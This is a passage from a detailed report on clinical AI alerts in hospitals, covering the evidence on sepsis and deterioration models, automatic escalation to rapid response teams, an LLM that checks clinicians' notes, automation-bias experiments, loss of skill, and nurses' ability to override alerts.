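The researchers also looked for changes in care that might have saved these patients, but found no clinically significant differences in treatments or in how often staff measured vital signs, so the large benefit has no known mechanism. They concede that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could explain the result. The alerts may still have helped, since a doctor can arrive earlier and make a better choice while giving the same drugs.

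In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied four medical units at Stanford that used the EDI with a threshold of 65. The software alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, with instructions to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. It did not require any particular treatment.

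The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. A patient whose highest score is 65.1 triggers the alert and one whose highest score is 64.9 does not, though the two are probably about equally ill. The researchers took about 950 patients within seven points of 65, fitted a line to the outcomes on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the threshold. Rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests, counted together, were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the threshold (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The same analysis of patients from before the alert went live found no significant gap.

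This is better evidence of cause than most alert studies offer, but it is fragile. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold. The estimated effect on deaths alone was close to zero, with an interval from 6.4 points fewer to 5.6 points more. The finding also applies only to patients with scores near 65, a threshold that would have caught 30% of the deteriorations at Yale.

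The Stanford result is also hard to interpret because a call to the rapid response team counted as a bad outcome. If the alert has already brought a doctor to the bedside, the nurse has less reason to call the team, so the count falls even if the patient is no better off. This substitution probably does not explain the whole result, because the estimated fall in intensive care transfers (7.5 points) was larger than the fall in team calls and arrests (4.1 points), though neither fall was statistically significant on its own.

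### RWJBarnabas and the automatic call

RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey system, used the same Epic score but wanted to increase team evaluations. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a committee began checking the EDI at the system's main hospital in February 2023 and adjusted it because it was too sensitive. It then set three score bands, with a red alert at 60 or above, and chose to send the alerts to the rapid response team instead of the attending doctor or bedside nurse.

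Thomas Nahass and colleagues published results from 11 hospitals and 23,132 patients in *NEJM AI* in 2026. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) is the fullest public account outside the journal. The software recalculates each patient's deterioration score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record and sends red alerts straight to the phones of the rapid response team on duty. It sends no alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

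Among high-risk patients, in-hospital mortality fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of death were 18% lower. The team evaluated 37.5% of high-risk patients, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not surge.

The unadjusted odds ratio is 0.76, compared with 0.82 after adjustment, so differences between the two groups of patients account for some of the fall in mortality. With a starting mortality of 23.1%, the adjusted ratio would give about 19.8%, or roughly 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, compared with 4.5 in the raw figures.

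Even 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients is a lot when only about 12 more patients per 100 got a team evaluation. To account for the whole drop, more than one in four of those extra evaluations would have had to save a life. The team may also have reached other patients sooner, which the percentages don't show, and ward staff may have become more alert to deterioration. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the notifications to the team.

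A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these from each other, or from anything else that changed in the same years. For example, the health system was still finishing its move to Epic's record software in 2024. If nurses began charting vital signs more often, the score would have had more chances to cross 60, and the high-risk group would have included some less severely ill patients. Adjustment corrects for this only to the extent that the record captures how ill patients were.

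Patients who scored just under 60 are the most useful comparison, because they were in the same hospitals with the same trained staff, but their scores did not trigger an automatic call to the team. If their mortality fell by a similar amount, that would suggest training or a general improvement was responsible. A fall only among patients above 60 would strengthen the case that the automatic call helped.

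Pennic writes that the study "proved" the benefit, which is a stronger claim than its design supports. More evaluations with no surge in transfers could mean that the team treated patients successfully on the ward, as he concludes, or that many of the extra patients did not need the team. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, claims only an association, which is more defensible.

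Randomised trials of related systems have had mixed results. Kollef and colleagues' 2014 trial, the closest to the RWJBarnabas arrangement, tested automated alerts to a rapid response team. Escobar reports that patients whose alerts were visible had shorter stays, but intensive care admissions and deaths did not change. A later trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use or not use a model that reads nurses' documentation. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the model and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. An early-warning system can apparently save lives, but that trial used a different model and provides little evidence on whether calling the team automatically is the best way to use one.

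### Whether automatic escalation removes the override

At RWJBarnabas, the team gets the alert automatically, whatever the bedside nurse thinks of it. If the alert went only to her, she could end the matter by closing it, so in that sense automatic escalation removes her ability to override it.

Automatic notification moved the decision to override an alert from the ward to the team. After the change, 62.5% of high-risk patients still had no team evaluation. The suppression rules must account for some of them, but for many of the others, a team member presumably looked at the chart or rang the ward and decided that a visit was unnecessary.

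That is probably an improvement where ward staff close alerts out of habit, since one careless click is no longer enough to dismiss an alert. But the team knows the patient less well, and it can tire of false alerts too. The second judgement may also merely repeat the first. If a team member phones and takes the nurse's word that the patient is fine, only the nurse has assessed the patient. Duke's remote nurses sometimes deferred to emergency doctors in this way.

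Kaiser's route has more steps, because a remote nurse, a rapid response nurse and a doctor each consider the patient. It protects best against ward staff who have stopped reading alerts, since they never get the raw alerts. It is also the most expensive in staff, and Escobar's team doubts that hospitals without a large network to share the remote nurses could afford it. Stanford's route is the cheapest to copy. It leaves the decision with the people who know the patient, and it works only if they hold the meeting that is meant to make them think.

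A second judgement can also lead to less treatment. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital where a monitoring system relayed abnormal vital signs to the rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. Over the same period, the number of patients with orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135. Calling an experienced team can prompt it to decide that a patient would not benefit from resuscitation, but a hospital that counts only transfers and drugs would record that decision as no response.

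### A language model that checks the clinician

The alerts discussed so far warn about the patient's condition. A newer kind comments on what the clinician has just written or decided. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of the care there. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped write the paper.

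When a clinician finished a part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sent the notes to the model, which returned a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green meant no concern and appeared as a tick.
- Yellow meant a moderate concern and appeared as a bell, which the clinician could open or ignore.
- Red meant a safety-critical problem and appeared as a pop-up, which the clinician had to acknowledge before going on.

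After acknowledging a red warning, the clinician could change the plan or leave it alone. Penda set the thresholds by describing red, yellow and green cases in the model's instructions and giving examples. In early tests the model gave too many red warnings about incomplete histories, so Penda relaxed the standard for histories. Warnings that arrived when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy came too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

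Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the others, the model ran silently, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025.

The study's main measure of response was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's final rating of at least one part of the record was red. At first this was 35–40% both for clinicians who had the tool and for those who didn't, so showing the warnings had made hardly any difference. Penda's staff reviewed the red warnings and judged them generally sound. They then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and told each one how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

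| Clinicians with the tool, compared with those without | First month | After active support began |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | 6% fewer (not significant) | 16% fewer |
| Treatment errors | 4% fewer (not significant) | 13% fewer |

The improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the support, because during the first month Penda also fixed a fault that had made the responses slow, and clinicians had more time to get used to the tool. Still, the model was the same throughout, and its effect on errors depended heavily on what the organisation did to support its use.

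Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red warnings. The share of visits in which the first verdict on some part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but did not fall in the other group. Alert fatigue would not produce that pattern. Clinicians may have learned to practise better, or to write notes that the model would rate more favourably.

The second possibility matters because the independent physicians who counted the errors also had only the notes to go on. Errors in history-taking fell most, by 32%, and a fuller note can remove such an error even if the clinician asked no better questions. The physicians agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients seen by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.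 Penda found no case in which the model's advice had directly caused harm.

Red warnings at Penda were right far more often than most sepsis alerts, largely because errors were so common. Reviewers found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment verdict stayed red, 54% where it stayed yellow and 34% where it was green. These figures include clinicians who never saw the warnings. They suggest that leaving a treatment in red was usually a mistake, though reviewers would have accepted the clinician's plan in about a third of cases. For diagnostic tests, the colours did not separate good decisions from bad ones at all.

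A falling "left in red" rate therefore reflects both fewer neglected warnings and fewer justified overrides. Penda ranked its clinicians on that rate, which gave them a reason to satisfy the model even when they disagreed with it. The drop in errors suggests that the benefits outweighed the harms there. But by the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool were leaving no visits in red. Some may have agreed with every warning, while others may have complied despite disagreeing. The clinicians who left the most visits in red improved for a while and then got worse again, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged from the tool.

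## Accepting an alert, or its silence, without checking

Alert logs, like Penda's records, cannot show whether a clinician who followed a warning had checked it. Most evidence about automation bias therefore comes from experiments in which researchers knowingly give clinicians wrong advice.

### How the two errors arise

Suppose the alert about the man on the surgical ward reaches a doctor who is covering three wards and has never met him. The prompt lists blood cultures, a broad-spectrum antibiotic and intravenous fluid, and she orders them all from her workstation. His fast pulse is due to internal bleeding, which the antibiotic does not treat. Her colleagues, seeing "sepsis" in his record, now have a reason to stop looking for another cause.

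A clinician who treats a patient for infection because of a wrong alert, without checking it, makes a commission error. If she examines the patient and still wrongly suspects an infection, she makes an ordinary misjudgement. Rules about timing can make it more tempting to skip the check. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026), a review of the SEP-1 quality measure, notes the criticism that the measure's strict requirements may encourage unnecessary broad-spectrum antibiotics, as well as fixed volumes of fluid for patients whose hearts or lungs cannot cope with them.

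An omission error starts with the absence of an alert. A 78-year-old woman arrives on the ward in the evening, slightly confused but without a fever. Her score is 12, below the threshold of 25, so no alert appears. The nurse wonders about the confusion, sees the low score and moves on to the next patient. The woman has sepsis, but her record contains only one set of vital signs, so the model had little data to use.

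The low score should have reassured the nurse less than it did. At the threshold that Wong's team examined at Michigan, version 2 of Epic's model raised no alert for 40% of septic patients and 83% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds of sepsis:

odds after no alert = odds before × (share of septic patients not flagged ÷ share of others not flagged)

The ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.83, or 0.48. If the nurse had put the chance of sepsis at 30% (odds of 0.43), the lack of an alert would lower it to about 17%. That is still about one in six, easily high enough to justify calling a doctor. The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate for patients who worry nurses as it is for everyone else.

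### Experiments with wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for every image. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

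| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily led towards too high a grade, which is equivalent to treating a healthy patient because an alert fired.

These figures probably overstate the harm. Every image came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have graded the 12 images without one. Some of the gap may reflect the help they got from correct suggestions, and the 12 images may have been harder to grade than the others.

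*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. In the mammography study, however, experience gave only partial protection, so a hospital can't assume that false alerts won't affect its senior staff.

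Both of those studies mainly concern advice that clinicians can see. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that tested what happens when the AI misses something. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is the closest of these experiments to the situation of a nurse reassured by a low score.

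Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model. According to MDedge, they recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and asked them to judge whether the patients in nine written cases had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half saw an explanation with each AI prediction. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and its explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when the model was systematically biased.

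The explanations did not prevent that fall, even though they showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

Clinicians can be misled even when they choose whether to consult the AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

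Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, those doctors must have scored about 28 points lower than the others on the remaining three.

People can trust advice less and still accept it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and nine doctors through a paid online panel. Each participant saw 21 short cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and the AI's advice was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right.

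Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the acceptance rate among actual answers may have been slightly higher.

Participants accepted 84% of the correct recommendations, so they were not accepting advice blindly. But feedback after every case, which showed that the tool was wrong about half the time, lowered their trust only modestly. The researchers did not verify that participants were clinicians. Most were nurses, who do not usually make diagnoses like these, and they lost only ten points in a game for a wrong answer.

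### Dermatologists who kept to their own answers

Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found nearly the opposite among 223 dermatologists, who had an average of 15 years' experience. They classified images of skin lesions with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The study measured two kinds of appropriate reliance:

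- When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the AI's answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%.
- When the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept it in 487 of 569 cases, or 86%.

The AI therefore led them to correct 139 wrong answers and to change 82 right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point on average. They also missed 1,245 chances to correct a mistake, so ignoring good advice was a larger problem in this study than following bad advice.

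The results probably differ from the mammography study's partly because the dermatologists had already given an answer when they saw the AI's. They also had more experience than many of the radiologists, and Küper found that experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less. The dermatologists had answered a single recruitment email to members of a professional association, so they may have been unusually confident or interested in AI.

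A very small study suggests how much training matters. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians real cases of children who might have autism. When the software's suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time and trainees never were. But these figures come from only about ten decisions, so one or two different answers would have changed them considerably.

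### Why sepsis alerts differ from the test cases

None of these experiments put a patient at risk or interrupted a clinician who was caring for several other patients. Clinicians might be more careful when a real patient could be harmed, or less careful when they are busy.

Sepsis alerts can be wrong more often than the AI in the mammography study was, although critics of such experiments often object that the AI was wrong far more often than a real tool would be. Sánchez makes this objection to the mammography study, where 30% of the test suggestions were wrong. At Michigan, 87% of the patients whom version 2 flagged did not have sepsis. The mammography experiment also began with ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas a nurse who finds only one true alert among her first ten learns to be suspicious. Clinicians are therefore probably less likely to accept a sepsis alert without checking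 than the radiologists were to accept a wrong grade.

The model is right much more often when it raises no alert than when it raises one. In every 1,000 encounters at Michigan, version 2 raised no alert for 812, and only 16 of those involved sepsis. A nurse who took "no alert" to mean "no sepsis" would be right 98% of the time. Most of that accuracy comes from sepsis being uncommon, since she would be right 96% of the time if she assumed that nobody had it. But she can't see this from the bedside, where the lack of an alert seems almost always correct. If people come to trust what has rarely been wrong, omission errors are the greater danger with sepsis models and also the harder kind to study.

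### Evidence from live alerts

If doctors often treated patients just because an alert fired, antibiotic use should rise when a hospital makes its alerts visible. It did not rise significantly at Penn, and doctors in Stanford's randomised evaluation did not order new antibiotics significantly more often when the alert was sent. Both results are reasons to doubt that commission errors were common at these sites, but neither rules out a small number.

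The Johns Hopkins figures give more reason for concern, because prescribers there confirmed about a quarter of the false alerts. Some may have simply agreed with the alert, while others may have had a reasonable suspicion that later tests ruled out. The records do not show what the prescribers would have thought without the alert.

A better test would compare antibiotic use among patients *without* sepsis, with alerts visible for some and hidden for others. MetroHealth randomly assigned patients to visible or hidden alerts, but its final analysis covered only those with sepsis, so it does not show how many other patients got antibiotics they did not need.

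Omission errors are harder to find because the alert log has no entry when the model stays silent. A hospital could compare how long septic patients missed by the model waited for treatment before and after the alert went live. If staff had begun to rely on the alert, those patients would wait longer even as flagged patients got faster care. The main TREWS comparison cannot show this because it included only patients who had an alert.

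Experience seems to affect responses to live alerts too. Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, surveyed staff caring for patients who had triggered San Diego's COMPOSER alert. Of the doctors with up to five years' experience, 14% said the alert had changed how they managed the patient, compared with none of the more experienced doctors.

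The researchers, some of whom had helped to develop the tool, suggest that these changes may have contributed to the fall in deaths. The same answers would also fit over-reliance, because the survey did not separate true alerts from false ones, and a junior doctor who changed course after a false alert may have harmed a patient. Only 76 of the 114 responses came from doctors, so at most ten doctors reported a change. The preprint had not been peer reviewed.

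Evidence of commission errors in real care is clearer outside sepsis. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

A randomised trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors were copying a language model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes from doctors who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

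They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the model's assessments directly, but that claim is too strong. If the model mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, the notes would look the same even if the doctors had copied it. The result does suggest that the chatbot did not steer the doctors' decisions far from usual practice.

### Loss of skill and the Polish colonoscopy study

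Over-reliance affects decisions while a tool is running. Clinicians who use a tool regularly may also perform worse when it is off. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, on the screen.

As Sánchez describes the study, four Polish centres introduced the AI into routine practice, and the researchers compared colonoscopies done *without* it in the three months before and the three months after. Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed 1,443 of these procedures. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Lower detection was still associated with the AI's introduction after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

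The drop is large if it reflects lost skill, but the study cannot establish that it does, because it was observational and had no comparison group of centres without the AI. The season may have mattered, or the patients may have differed between the two periods. For example, if the centres tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The endoscopists may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully, which would be easier to reverse. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

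Even a real loss would not mean that the centres should give up the AI. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 14.4 percentage points. In another it raised the share by 8.8. Suppose that procedures without AI lose 6 points. The two effects balance when:

gain with AI × share of procedures with AI = 6 × share without AI

With a gain of 14.4 points, the centres would have a net gain in adenoma detection if they used AI in more than 29% of procedures. With a gain of 8.8 points, they would need to use it in more than 41%. The calculation treats all adenomas alike, though in the first of those trials the gain was mostly in small ones. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer.

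Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. The study is a reason to run a proper trial, in which some endoscopists at each centre start using AI later than others.

The endoscopy result may not carry over to sepsis. Endoscopists using AI get help with the skill in question throughout the examination. San Diego's nurses each received fewer than two alerts per month, so they still get plenty of practice recognising sick patients by themselves. A ward that uses a score to screen every patient all day is closer to the endoscopy case. A hospital could check for lost skill by measuring how quickly staff recognise sepsis when the software is down, though outages are short and disrupt much else.

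### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Explanations** have the most discouraging results, judging by the trial of biased models. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations that software computes after the prediction, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Even an accurate explanation of a sepsis alert may not help a doctor judge it. COMPOSER's alert lists the factors that contributed most to the score. For the man on the surgical ward, that list might be "pulse, temperature, white cell count", which would not help a doctor distinguish sepsis from the after-effects of an operation.

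**Warnings about accuracy** have worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

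That is about half of the 14 points that doctors lost to faulty advice in the 2025 trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The doctors saw the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so the trial can't show which helped. Other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they might make themselves. Doctors can also accept the traffic light without checking it, and a green light could make them more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

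**Showing uncertainty** is one remedy Dratsch proposed after the mammography study, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports these as suggestions, not as remedies his team had tested. Leroy and colleagues cite research in which showing a model's uncertainty brought clinicians' trust closer to its accuracy. A hospital using Epic's model could replace "score 31" with something like "about one in eight patients with this alert has sepsis", but the figure would have to come from its own patients.

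Sánchez recommends that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, and calls this calibrated reliance. Küper's dermatology study gives the habit some indirect support, since clinicians who had already answered rarely abandoned a correct answer. But they also rarely corrected a wrong one, so the habit may replace over-reliance with stubbornness. The study did not compare them with dermatologists who saw the advice from the start.

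Committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's output does not prevent false reassurance either. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports how trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a grade because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

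The remedy is also awkward to apply to sepsis alerts. A radiologist already has an image to judge, but a nurse may not think of sepsis until the alert appears. The software could prompt her to assess the patient before it shows the score, but she would already know from an interruptive alert that the score is high. The remedy would work better on ward rounds, where staff could record their level of concern about each patient before opening the list of scores.

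**Training** did not protect the 44 doctors in the 2025 trial from faulty advice, though the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without their 20-hour course. A more specific form of training would deliberately give clinicians wrong advice in a safe setting so that they learn to recognize it. Choudhury's experiment happened to do something similar, showing participants 11 wrong recommendations and telling them the truth after each one. Their trust fell slightly over the 21 cases in the series without a time limit, but not in the series with 45 seconds per case. The two series used different cases, so the time limit may not be the reason. The experiment had no group without feedback and no later test, so it can't show whether such practice works.

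### Dismissing most alerts and deferring to the rest

A clinician can be too quick to dismiss some alerts and too quick to follow others in the same week. Suppose a nurse gets 20 sepsis alerts. She closes 17 of them because they concern patients she has looked after for days, and she is sure she knows why their scores are high. The other three concern new arrivals about whom she has no view of her own, so, without examining them, she asks the doctor to start treatment for all three. If each alert has a 13% chance of being right, there is a 66% chance that none of the three has sepsis.

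She checked none of the 20 patients, although someone reading the log would see that she dismissed 85% of her alerts and might take her for a sceptic. In each case she did whatever was easiest, accepting or dismissing the alert depending on how well she knew the patient. Küper cites earlier research that people who are confident in a decision are less likely to change it after advice. The Chicago clinicians found the alert most useful for new admissions, which may be a sensible use of extra information or an early form of this habit.

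Frequent false alerts can also make the absence of an alert seem more reassuring. If a model often flags patients needlessly, a nurse may assume that it is oversensitive and would have flagged anyone who was really ill. That assumption would have been wrong for version 1 of Epic's model, which missed two-thirds of septic patients at Michigan despite its many false alerts.

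## Who may overrule an alert: hospital policy, liability and regulation

A clinician can judge an alert correctly and still be unable to act on that judgement. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure who arrived by ambulance at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, and set off a sepsis alert. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, who was helping in the emergency department, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the extra fluid could flood her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

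This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. If it is accurate, Hart examined the patient and reached a view, rather than ignoring alerts or trusting them blindly. But he could act on that view without further conflict only because a doctor happened to be nearby.

### Why declining can cost a nurse more than complying

*Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a similar June 2023 account from the Wall Street Journal. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, got an alert that a patient had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because it had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia, which can alter the white cell count that sepsis tools often use. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for any flagged patient unless a doctor approved an override. The Journal reported that she drew the patient's blood as instructed.

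A nurse can follow an alert in a few minutes, and nobody asks her to explain why. To decline it, she has to find a doctor and make a case. If she declines 20 alerts and is 95% sure each time, on average she will be right about 19 of them and wrong about one. Nobody will notice the 19 patients she spared a needless test, but the record of the missed case will show that the software gave a warning and that she stopped the response. She may therefore follow an alert she is fairly sure is false, because she would take much of the blame for a missed case, while most of the harm from a needless test or bag of fluid falls on the patient.

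Overriding an alert can take more effort when the screen requires a reason but doesn't list the true one. Trainee doctors at Penn State ran into this problem when their patients were already being treated for sepsis.

Rank also affects how easily a clinician can overrule an alert. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a nurse named Sarro, who worked with Duke's sepsis system, recalls that nurses passing on an alert gathered information "to arm ourselves for that phone call". A nurse who wants to stop an alert may need just as much preparation, and she may not know why the system raised it. Duke's system gave no reasons, so staff came up with their own explanations. One nurse believed that it searched the record for keywords, which it did not, and one doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians.

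Managers can also watch response rates. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* reports that Yale tracks how promptly staff acknowledge high eCART scores and whether they finish the steps that follow. Nurses there complete a sepsis screen, an assessment of how worried they are, or both, for more than 90% of flagged patients. By contrast, staff acknowledged only 13% of at least 140,000 alerts from Epic's sepsis model in the first ten months of 2023. AgileMD sells eCART, and the first percentage counts patients while the second counts alerts. Nurses can complete a screen without agreeing with the score, so Yale's measure leaves room for an override. A dashboard that counted how often treatment followed an alert would leave much less room, because even justified overrides would lower the ward's rate.

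The Journal also reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union, in which 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they could override it, 31% (about 7% of everyone surveyed) said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns against these tools, nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and the question covered staffing as well as care. Neither the survey nor the individual accounts can show how often nurses across hospitals feel unable to override an algorithm.

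In the magazine of National Nurses United, Beebe says that "everybody on my unit knows" the sepsis warning system does not help, and that it never fired for some patients she sent to intensive care. If she is right, the ward was working around a known fault, which is closer to normalisation of deviance than a hospital never having checked its model. But nurses who complain about a fault have not come to accept it, and we cannot tell from her account whether managers had.

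In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Hagland (2026) interviews the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, a national nursing organisation. Goettl worries that nurses receive tools that were designed without them and may add to their work. But he is hopeful about sepsis models because they can detect gradual changes, such as a pulse that climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours.

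### The hospitals' case for standard protocols

Nurses and doctors also dismiss correct alerts. In the stricter count of TREWS alerts at Johns Hopkins, prescribers dismissed 29% of alerts for septic patients who went on to need days of antibiotics. A protocol protects patients from the mistakes of tired or inexperienced clinicians and makes care depend less on who is on duty.

A protocol can also give nurses more authority. Ochsner's let nurses order a lactate test themselves, so a nurse who suspected sepsis did not have to wait for a doctor or persuade anyone first.

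Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its systems. If Mitchell's estimate is right, that would be good performance for an alert of this kind. He also seems to be describing the programme that Escobar's team linked to lower mortality, so the burden he describes, even if real, may be worth bearing.

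The hospitals' case is stronger for compulsory assessment than for compulsory treatment. An unnecessary assessment takes some of a nurse's time, but unnecessary fluid could have seriously harmed Hart's patient. A hospital could require an assessment after every alert but let the bedside nurse pause the treatment by recording a reason. The software would then page a doctor to decide within, say, 15 minutes. This would still protect against careless dismissal, and Hart could have paused the fluid himself instead of relying on a doctor overhearing him.

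### Liability for following and for overriding

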